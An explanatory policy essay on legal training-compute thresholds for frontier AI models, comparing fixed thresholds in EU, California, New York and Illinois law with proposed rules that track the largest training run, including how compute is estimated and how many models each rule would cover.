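# Training-compute thresholds that follow the largest AI model

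## Why compute thresholds need to move, and two rules for moving them

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A company that uses more operations than that to train an artificial intelligence model takes on special safety duties, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents, that don't apply to makers of smaller models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all set thresholds, and all four chose a fixed number that changes only when someone amends it. The largest training runs have been growing several-fold a year, so the same number covers a different set of models each year. Some researchers have suggested tying the threshold to the largest model instead, so that it moves automatically. No legislature appears to have adopted such a rule in full.

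### What the lines count

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chipmakers advertise speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total count.

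Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip capable of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. It would take longer in practice, because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

Numbers this large make sense mainly in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude above a run of 10^25 and costs roughly ten times as much. Heim and Koessler put the 2024 price of renting chips for the final run at about $70 million for the larger and $7 million for the smaller, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2.

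Laws and researchers differ on which stages of training count toward the compute total. Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first run on a broad range of data. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% when they wrote. The European and American laws also count the later stages.

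### Why regulators use compute as a first filter

Regulators want to know which models are dangerous, but nobody can measure that before a model exists. Developers can, however, calculate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and they plan it carefully because millions of dollars are at stake. A compute threshold therefore allows duties to begin while training is still under way. This matters for a precaution like guarding the model against theft, which comes too late if it starts only after test results are in.

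The case for using compute also depends on a link between compute and danger, which Heim and Koessler draw in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts its data, and researchers have charted this relationship in curves called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with wider abilities. Wider abilities tend to mean more risk, because people can misuse them and because they come to rely on the model more heavily. Each step is only a tendency, and Heim and Koessler call the result a very crude proxy. They would therefore use it only to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models should then determine what safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler compare this with American environmental practice, where finding a pollutant above a set concentration leads to a fuller study of the site.

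They also think compute is hard to game. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, but one facing a capability test could train the model to do badly on it. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. And because big runs are expensive, a high enough threshold applies to firms that can afford the paperwork. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this last point its main argument, defending thresholds as the best available way to keep regulation light for everybody else.

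The main critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a single threshold. She also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a higher or lower number. Cohere's companion paper for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), points out that Falcon 180B performed worse than Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. The example is fair, but Llama-3 8B came out about seven months later. It therefore weakens the case for using compute to compare models from different times much more than the case for using it to rank models built with the same methods. A first filter mostly needs that ranking, provided that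 somebody keeps the threshold at the right level.

### The fixed thresholds now in law

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later US rules have used the same threshold.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, as Heim and Koessler describe it, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These obligations began to apply in August 2025. A provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing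 that its model poses no such risk.

Three American states set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California was the first, with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, although he had publicly questioned a year earlier whether compute was the right test. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest requirements apply to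 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those who earn less have a lighter transparency report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Lawmakers overhauled the act in 2026, and it now uses the same compute threshold and revenue test as California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that the compute threshold is 10^26 in New York, California and Illinois.

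Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It has the same compute threshold as the other two laws and similar duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights one requirement the other two lack, a yearly audit by an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts those audits in 2028. It counts compute as California does, including any compute a developer uses to modify an earlier model.

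### Two pressures in opposite directions

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold of 10^26 was twice that and covered no models, while the European threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of it. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 and perhaps a handful above 10^25. By April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited estimates of 2 publicly available models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25.

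Compute thresholds need to move because the compute used to train models is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning put the growth at four to five times a year over the past decade. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run today uses 10^27 FLOP and that the record grows 4.5 times a year. The record would reach about 10^28 FLOP after 18 months and about 10^29 after three years, and a threshold fixed at 10^27 would cover every model trained above that level in the meantime. Kumar and Manning expect the number of such models added each year to rise. Falling prices also allow more developers to train them. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the computing that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips. These trends are reasons to raise the threshold, so that a small regulator doesn't have to supervise dozens of ordinary models and start-ups don't face duties meant for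 the largest companies.

Heim and Koessler caution that cheaper chips change who can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but not what the resulting model can do. A regulator who raises the threshold because prices have fallen saves work but accepts more risk. In their view, a better reason to raise it is experience showing that models just above the threshold are harmless, so the regulator can stop reviewing them.

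Algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a unit of training compute produces, pushes the other way. Better designs and training methods raise it every year. If efficiency improved sixfold a year (again an assumption), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now, and a model that had it would fall well below the threshold in all three states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. It also lists other ways to reach the same ability with less training compute, including distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and letting a finished model use more computing on each answer. Heim and Koessler report estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.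 California's legislators acknowledged the problem in a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), which in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy says that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

A regulator has to lower the threshold to keep watching the same level of capability, but raise it to keep the workload steady. As efficiency improves, more developers can reach a given capability, many of them small, so a threshold that follows capability downwards also covers start-ups and university groups. Heim and Koessler call this a regulatory dilemma. They add that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might have to fall, since society may also get better or worse at defending itself against a given capability.

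I think the disagreement is really about what the threshold is for.

A compute threshold meant to give governments a view of the newest and least understood models should rise as those models use more compute. If the aim is instead to catch every model above some level of danger, the threshold should fall as that level takes less compute to reach. Either way it has to move, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) accordingly calls for any threshold to come with a mechanism for updating it. The European Commission can amend its threshold, but someone must decide to do so each time, whereas an automatic rule would change the number without a new decision.

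### The leader rule and the offset rule

Write F(t) for the largest run: the compute of the biggest training run completed up to date t. Because it is a record, F(t) can rise or stand still but never fall. Write T(t) for the threshold on the same date. The leader rule sets the threshold at the record itself:

T(t) = F(t)

The offset rule sets it a fixed factor k below the record:

T(t) = F(t)/k

The usual choice is k = 10, which sets the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run. The leader rule is the offset rule with k = 1, so the two differ only in how far below the largest run they set the threshold.

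Under either rule, the law covers a model whose training compute is at least T(t). Existing statutes use "greater than", but a leader rule with that wording would cover no model once the record run was complete, because the largest model's compute would equal the threshold, not exceed it.

Five hypothetical models illustrate the rules. The largest, Elm, was trained with 10^27 FLOP. A year later, a sixth model, Fir, sets a new record of 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, in line with the assumed growth rate. In the table, the regulator applies the new threshold to old models as well as new ones.

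| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Leader rule, before Fir | Leader rule, after Fir | Offset rule (k = 10), before Fir | Offset rule (k = 10), after Fir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | | 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Alder | 2 × 10^25 | no | no | no | no |
| Birch | 8 × 10^25 | no | no | no | no |
| Cedar | 2 × 10^26 | no | no | covered | no |
| Dogwood | 6 × 10^26 | no | no | covered | covered |
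| Elm | 10^27 | covered | no | covered | covered |
| Fir | 4.5 × 10^27 | not yet trained | covered | not yet trained | covered |

The leader rule covers one model at a time, first Elm and then Fir. Elm drops out on the day Fir takes the record, although nothing about Elm has changed. The offset rule covers three models both before and after Fir's release, because Fir replaces Cedar. Dogwood stays covered until the record passes 6 × 10^27. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would have kept Cedar, for a total of four models after Fir's release, and the European threshold of 10^25 would have covered all six.

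On these assumed figures, the offset rule initially sets the threshold at 10^26, the same as the three states' current threshold. The two thresholds will differ once a new model sets the next training-compute record.

Heim and Koessler describe three places to put a threshold. A threshold above the existing frontier focuses on the models whose abilities are hardest to predict, at some risk of missing dangerous ones. A threshold that includes the models at the frontier, which they drew as the top order of magnitude, lets a government check developers' claims about systems already in use. A lower threshold adds a margin of safety but burdens the developers of many harmless models. The leader rule belongs with the first approach, which is the narrowest, and the offset rule with k = 10 matches the second.

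Neither formula has a term for efficiency, so both rules address the pressure to raise the threshold but not the pressure to lower it. Suppose a year's progress lets some developer match Elm with a sixth of the compute, about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. California's fixed threshold would cover that model, but the offset rule's threshold, by then 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would not.

### Where the idea came from

Before any fixed compute threshold became law, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) had suggested one that would move automatically, though downwards. An appendix to their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, considers how a law might define the models it covers. Their simplest option was a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. Because efficiency gains would make that threshold less effective over time, they suggested that a formula could lower it as new models did better on standard tests, much as American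 law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

Another of their options is to regulate only models that can be expected to be more capable than those already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. This threshold would rise as evidence of safety came in. But they point out that a new model may use no more compute than a safe one and still be riskier, because it has a better algorithm or better data. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention that some of them preferred to define frontier models as those that use more training compute than systems already deployed. This is an early form of the leader rule, though it compares new models with deployed systems rather than with every completed training run.

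Hooker made the general case for moving thresholds in July 2024. She argued that fixed limits work when the thing measured is stable, like birth weight or blood alcohol, and that compute is not. Her examples of better practice include the EU's poverty line, set at 60% of median income. The offset rule is similar in that it also uses a fixed fraction of a moving reference, but it follows the largest model rather than the median.

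Hooker herself proposed directing scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked on an index of several measures including compute. Cohere's paper likewise refers to the upper percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks. A percentile rule fixes the share of models covered, so a top-10-percent rule covers ten models out of a hundred, whether the tenth is close in size to the first or a thousand times smaller. The offset rule instead covers every model within a fixed distance of the largest, so the number covered can vary. Hooker is therefore a source for the principle of a dynamic threshold, but not for either of the two rules.

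Heim and Koessler mentioned both rules in the August 2024 version of their paper. They criticised Hooker's treatment of compute as lacking nuance but agreed that thresholds would need updating. In one sentence, they gave two examples of a threshold that moves automatically: one tied to the highest-compute model at any time, and the other an order of magnitude below it. They did not choose between the two, but they insisted that regulators should keep the power to adjust even an automatic threshold as they learn more about which models are risky.

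In April 2025, Kumar and Manning named this family "frontier-connected thresholds", meaning any threshold defined by its distance from the largest training run to date. Their worked example is the offset rule with a factor of ten, for which their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028.

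## Finding out how large the largest training run is

A developer today compares its model with a number in the statute, but under the leader rule or the offset rule it would compare the model with another company's training run. Companies usually keep the size of their runs secret, so a regulator has to find F(t), the compute of the largest run so far, before it can apply either rule. It can require developers to report their figures, or it can estimate them from outside.

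### Asking the developers

A developer can work out its training compute from its own records in two ways, and the European Commission (2025) accepts both in its guidelines on the AI Act. One way starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is each chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips reached in practice. The other way starts from the design of the model. For the standard kind of language model it is approximately:

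C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 counts about two operations per parameter when a token passes forward through the model and about four more when the training program works backward to adjust the parameters. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

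The Commission asks developers for an estimate that, in their best judgement, is within 30% of the true figure, with their assumptions written down. It doesn't expect exact figures, partly because a developer may have to make the estimate before training ends. If every developer kept to that margin, the reported record could be at most about 1.4 times the true one, an error that an offset of ten can absorb.

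The European Commission already has much of what it needs to find out how large the largest training run is. Developers must notify it of any model above the threshold, keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources they used, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore list the largest runs behind models on the European market, but not those behind models that developers keep out of Europe.

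Someone would still have to check the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log the chip-hours, user and model for every job on its chips, and let auditors test the log. They argue that with extra safeguards the error could stay around 6% even if a company tried to cheat. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI research, but it would also show how many chip-hours went into a given model. Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its compute among uses, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. These disclosures are voluntary, however, and F(t) depends on whichever developer has the most compute, which may have disclosed nothing.

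### Estimating from outside

The main source of outside estimates is Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems. When a developer has published its training compute, Epoch enters that figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that researchers otherwise use the same two formulas as the Commission. They prefer to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how much of the chips' capacity was used.

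GPT-4 shows how the hardware method works. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips could have performed 6.1 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch gives 30 to 50% of full speed as typical for large runs, which puts the total between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch places GPT-4 in its least certain class because the chip count and dates are second-hand.

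When not even leaks are available, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's score. This works only if the unknown model gained capability from compute about as efficiently as the models on the curve. A developer with better methods gets high scores from less compute, so the curve overstates how much it used. These estimates are an awkward basis for a compute threshold, since the regulator would be measuring capability and converting it into FLOP. Epoch warns against using them to study how benchmarks relate to compute.

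Epoch grades its compute estimates by their margin of error, using ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The range extends a factor of about 3 either way for a "Confident" estimate, 10 for a "Likely" one, and 31 for a "Speculative" one. The offset in the standard offset rule is also a factor of 10, the same as the margin of error for a "Likely" estimate.

The number format used in training is another source of uncertainty. Chips can train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and an Nvidia H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit ones. The Commission and Epoch both count every operation equally, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates but not the format can be wrong by a factor of two. In a reply in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov revised a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models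 after Anthropic said that outsiders overestimate its compute. Nesov now thinks about a quarter of that is plausible, with half as many chips, each doing half as many operations because Anthropic trained in 16-bit.

The largest training run known to Epoch is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) used the same record in September 2025, and Epoch still listed it after July 2026. But in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year. At that rate, the record would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP within twelve months. Either no run has exceeded Grok 4's by much, or one has and outsiders can't tell. The hypothetical record-holder Elm, at 10^27 FLOP, uses twice as much training compute as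 Grok 4.

The number of chips a company has sets a loose upper limit on the size of its largest training run. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, which rules out most companies but not the biggest. Epoch estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 GPUs. Running at 40% of its 8-bit speed for 100 days, it could perform about 10^28 FLOP, twenty times as much as the largest known run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes similar estimates of each leading company's total compute, but companies also use compute for research and serving customers, so the total is a poor guide to the size of a company's largest run.

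### Which operations count

To rank training runs, every developer has to count the same things. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it lists many exceptions. Epoch's rule is narrower in some respects. It counts pre-training and the later stages, including reinforcement learning, but leaves out supporting work such as making synthetic data. A regulator who took one company's figure from a report to the Commission and another's from Epoch would be comparing different quantities.

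Reinforcement learning used to add little to a model's training compute. In an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. But the compute used for such training was then growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI suggested it could soon make up most of the total. Suppose that Elm used 7 × 10^26 of its 10^27 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, and that a rival used 8 × 10^26 for pre-training alone. Elm holds the record if reinforcement learning counts, but the rival holds it if only pre-training does, as Heim and Koessler would prefer.

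Generating synthetic data, which is training text that other models write, takes less compute but still adds to the total. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, Epoch's essay estimates that it took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The Commission counts this compute if the data is private, even for samples the developer discards, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It doesn't count the compute for generating public synthetic data or for training a reward model, the separate model that grades answers during reinforcement learning.

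Both rules are less sensitive than a fixed threshold to changes in what counts as training compute, because they depend on ratios between runs. If counting another item adds 20% to every developer's total, F(t) and each model's own figure both rise by 20%, and coverage stays the same. Coverage can change only if the item adds a different percentage for different developers. Under a fixed threshold, even a uniform 20% increase can push a model over the line.

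Distillation is harder to handle because the student model gets much of its ability from a teacher that someone else may have trained. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total. This is a serious gap when identifying dangerous models but the safer choice for finding the record. If the teacher's training counted, a small model distilled from Elm with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of its own would have a total of 1.02 × 10^27 FLOP. It would replace Elm as the record holder, and the leader rule would no longer cover Elm.

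Later fine-tuning has the same effect. As California and Illinois count compute, anyone who used 10^25 FLOP to modify Elm would set a record 1% higher. The Commission also counts the compute behind models that a developer merges, so merging two models of 6 × 10^26 FLOP each could set a record of 1.2 × 10^27 with hardly any new training. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute. One remedy would be to apply the same test to records, so that a modified model could set one only if the new training used more than a third of the original's compute. That would stop the threshold from rising slightly with each new version, while the law could still count the full total when deciding whether the modified model is covered.

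### Which runs can set the record

Whether a run moves the threshold and whether the law regulates the model are separate questions, and either can be true without the other. Most of the hard cases are easier when the two are kept apart. Leaving a run out of the record generally keeps the threshold lower, so the law covers more models, while including it raises the threshold for everyone.

Unreleased models are the most important case. Epoch AI says its counts include only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, but a company may use its largest model only internally or as a teacher to train smaller ones. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could train a teacher above the EU's threshold, never offer it in Europe, and sell a student model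 trained with less compute. A regulator who wants to know about the newest models has good reason to make developers report unreleased ones. It is less clear whether those models should also raise the threshold, since the public would see the threshold jump without seeing what caused it.

An abandoned run should probably not count. If a company uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP on a run and scraps the result, the leader rule would set the threshold at a model that no longer exists and cover nobody. But a company can stop a run early and keep using a version saved partway through, so the rule needs a test for abandonment, such as whether anyone uses any version of the model.

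A regulator can't compel a company with no business in its territory to report, so it would have to rely on outside estimates of foreign runs. When Epoch AI looked for Chinese models above 10^25 FLOP, it searched two Chinese leaderboards for high-scoring models and then estimated their training compute. Suppose it estimated a Chinese run at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, to within a factor of 10. Counting that run would triple the offset threshold for every American developer, even though the true figure could be 3 × 10^26, which is below Elm's. The well-known companies also aren't the only ones with enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

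A very large model built for one task, such as weather forecasting, could also raise the threshold and exempt unrelated general-purpose models. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text, with exceptions for models that lack generality. A similar test would keep a weather model from counting as the largest, but a video generator might need one of those exceptions to be excluded.

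### Why the largest estimate is usually too large

Suppose ten developers have each completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, and a regulator estimates the size of each run from outside. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, close to the precision of Epoch's "Confident" class. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the regulator's estimate of F(t) is the largest of the ten, and because the runs are all the same size, that is the estimate with the largest upward error.

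The average maximum of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, that is 1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^0.46 ≈ 2.9. The regulator would typically put the record at 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^27, and the offset threshold would rise by the same factor, from 10^26 to 2.9 × 10^26. Cedar, at 2 × 10^26, would escape coverage, although it should be covered. The leader rule would do worse, because it would set the threshold at 2.9 × 10^27, and each of the ten developers, knowing that it had used only 10^27, could correctly answer that its model fell short.

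Less precise estimates make the overshoot much larger. The table keeps the ten equal runs and converts Epoch's ranges into standard deviations.

| Epoch AI's class | 90% range | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Typical overshoot | Offset threshold (should be 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 0.29 | 2.8 times | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 0.61 | 8.6 times | 8.6 × 10^26 |
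| Speculative | factor of 31 | 0.91 | 25 times | 2.5 × 10^27 |

With "Speculative" estimates, the offset threshold would end up above every run that anyone had actually completed.

Assuming ten equal runs is pessimistic, because the overshoot shrinks when one run is well ahead and a smaller run needs a larger error to overtake it. If Elm and Dogwood, at 10^27 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, were the only contenders and the standard deviation were 0.3, the typical overshoot would be about 1.2 times. Searching harder for large runs increases the overshoot by adding candidates. Errors that all the estimates share, such as assuming that everybody's chips ran faster than they did, raise or lower the whole list and don't grow with its length. Because the rule tracks a record, an overestimate that sets the record stays in force until someone corrects it or a real run overtakes it, while an underestimate of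 a smaller run has no effect.

A regulator could subtract the expected overshoot, but the right correction depends on how close together the runs' true sizes are, which the regulator doesn't know either. Reported figures reduce the estimation error that causes the overshoot.

### The secrecy problem

A developer needs to know the threshold, T(t), to find out whether its model is covered. With an offset of ten, anyone who knows the threshold can multiply it by ten to get the leader's compute, F. A published threshold of 10^26 FLOP would reveal that a developer had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP. If the threshold rose to 4.5 × 10^26 the following spring, competitors would learn the size of the new run and roughly when it finished, and with so few companies at the top they could probably guess whose it was. Under the leader rule, the published number would be F itself.

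Developers regard this information as valuable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that AI companies rarely share training data of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that publishing the company's training measurements gave competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that disclosing its compute puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. All three were explaining why their companies had decided to publish something anyway, so companies can evidently tolerate the disadvantage, at least when they choose what to disclose and when.

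Developers could report their training compute confidentially, and the Commission already has a duty to protect the trade secrets it collects under the AI Act. But if the threshold is secret too, developers can't tell whether the law applies to them. The regulator would have to collect figures from everyone above some lower number, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, and tell each developer privately whether its model was covered. Companies could then no longer know their duties while planning a run, which is one of the main reasons for using compute. The regulator's answers would also reveal information about the largest run. If Cedar's developer learned that its model was covered and Birch's that its model was not, the two could work out together that the record lay between 8 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

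Rounding the threshold hides more about the record and has smaller drawbacks. The regulator could always round down to steps of half an order of magnitude (10^26, 3.2 × 10^26, 10^27 and so on). After Fir's record of 4.5 × 10^27, the exact offset threshold would be 4.5 × 10^26 and the published one 3.2 × 10^26. Competitors would know Fir's size only to within a factor of about three, and the rule would still cover Dogwood, Elm and Fir. With steps of a whole order of magnitude, the published threshold would stay at 10^26 and Cedar would also remain covered. Rounding to the nearest step would avoid some of that extra coverage, but it would sometimes set the threshold too high and exempt models that ought to be covered. Rounding also hides little on the day the threshold moves, because everyone then knows that the record has just crossed a step. Publishing the threshold only on fixed dates would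 make it harder to tell when that happened.

The regulator could also base the threshold on the third-largest run, which is the median of the top five, instead of the largest. A single bad estimate would then matter much less. With ten equal runs and errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the third-largest estimate is typically 1.6 times too high, compared with 2.9 times for the largest. A developer that set a record on purpose also couldn't move the threshold far with only one run. As a precedent, Epoch AI defines frontier language models as those among the five largest by compute when they came out, and fits its growth trend to that group.

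When the threshold is tied to the third-largest run, the number of models it covers depends on the factor. Before Fir, the third-largest run is Cedar, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold ten times lower, at 2 × 10^25, would cover all five models, including the small ones that the offset rule was meant to exclude. A factor of two would put the threshold at 10^26 and, in this example, would cover the same three models as the offset rule both before and after Fir. If the threshold were set at the third-largest run, the leader rule would become a rule that covers the top three. In any version, the regulator should count only one run per developer, or a company with three large models could fill the top three places alone.

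If the threshold is based on the third-largest run, anyone who knows the factor can use the published threshold to work out the compute of Cedar, a smaller rival's model, instead of the leader's. Rounding down protects Cedar's developer too, and combined with confidential reports it gives a fairly accurate threshold that reveals little about any company. The drawback of using the third-largest run is that when one company pulls far ahead, the threshold barely moves, and the companies left behind keep duties that an offset from the largest run would have lifted.

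## How many models each rule covers

A regulator that knows the size of the largest run can work out how many models it would have to supervise. Under the leader rule, the number depends on how often someone trains a new largest model, and under the offset rule, on how many developers train models nearly as large as the largest. Kumar and Manning give the fullest forecast, using the same simulation for fixed and offset thresholds.

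### Forecasting the next few years

The simulation starts from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which had about 450 entries with a compute estimate. A model can qualify for the list by, for example, setting a new state of the art, having a million monthly users, or costing more than $1 million to train. Kumar and Manning used the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because many of that year's smaller models weren't on the list yet.

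Kumar and Manning first projected how much computing the world would devote to AI. Total training compute in Epoch's list grew 6.3 times a year, while Romeo Dean's forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* had compute for AI growing 3.4 times a year. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, for a combined growth rate of 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and to running finished models.

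The simulation then calculates the size of each year's largest training run from the largest-model share, the fraction of the year's training compute for released models that goes into the largest one. GPT-3 took about 46% of the total in 2020, but the largest model of 2022, Google's Minerva, took 15%. For each future year, the simulation draws a share at random between 5% and 50%, with half of the draws below about 16%.

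The last step divides the rest of the compute among smaller models. Kumar and Manning found that the division had followed much the same curve every year:

A(m) = m^a

Here m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, and A(m) is the fraction of the year's compute that went into models of that size or smaller. The exponent a stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. When it is exactly 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, models in the next order of magnitude down use 9%, and so on. The program fills each size range with randomly drawn models until it has used up that range's compute, then counts how many models exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times.

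| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, new that year | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, new that year | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, new that year | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Within one order of magnitude, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
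| Within one and a half orders, new that year | 20 | 22 | 24 | 23 |

Kumar and Manning give running totals for fixed thresholds and yearly counts for offset ones. To make the two comparable, the third and fourth rows show how much the median total rises from each year to the next. In 2028, the European threshold would cover about 48 new models and the American one about 34, compared with 15 for the offset rule at a factor of ten.

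The 90% ranges are wide. By the end of 2028, they run from 103 to 306 total models above 10^25 FLOP and from 45 to 148 above 10^26. For the offset rule, the range is 6 to 35 models a year.

In the median forecast, three models have passed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. This would put the offset threshold above 10^27 FLOP, far higher than both fixed thresholds. Only 27 models would have passed 10^27 FLOP by then, a third as many as would have passed 10^26.

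The totals for fixed thresholds also depend heavily on how much compute there is. When Kumar and Manning gave the two growth estimates equal weight, the median 2028 total for the 10^25 threshold rose from 165 to 195. When they assumed that 70 to 90% of AI compute goes into training, it rose to 221.

### Why the offset count is steady

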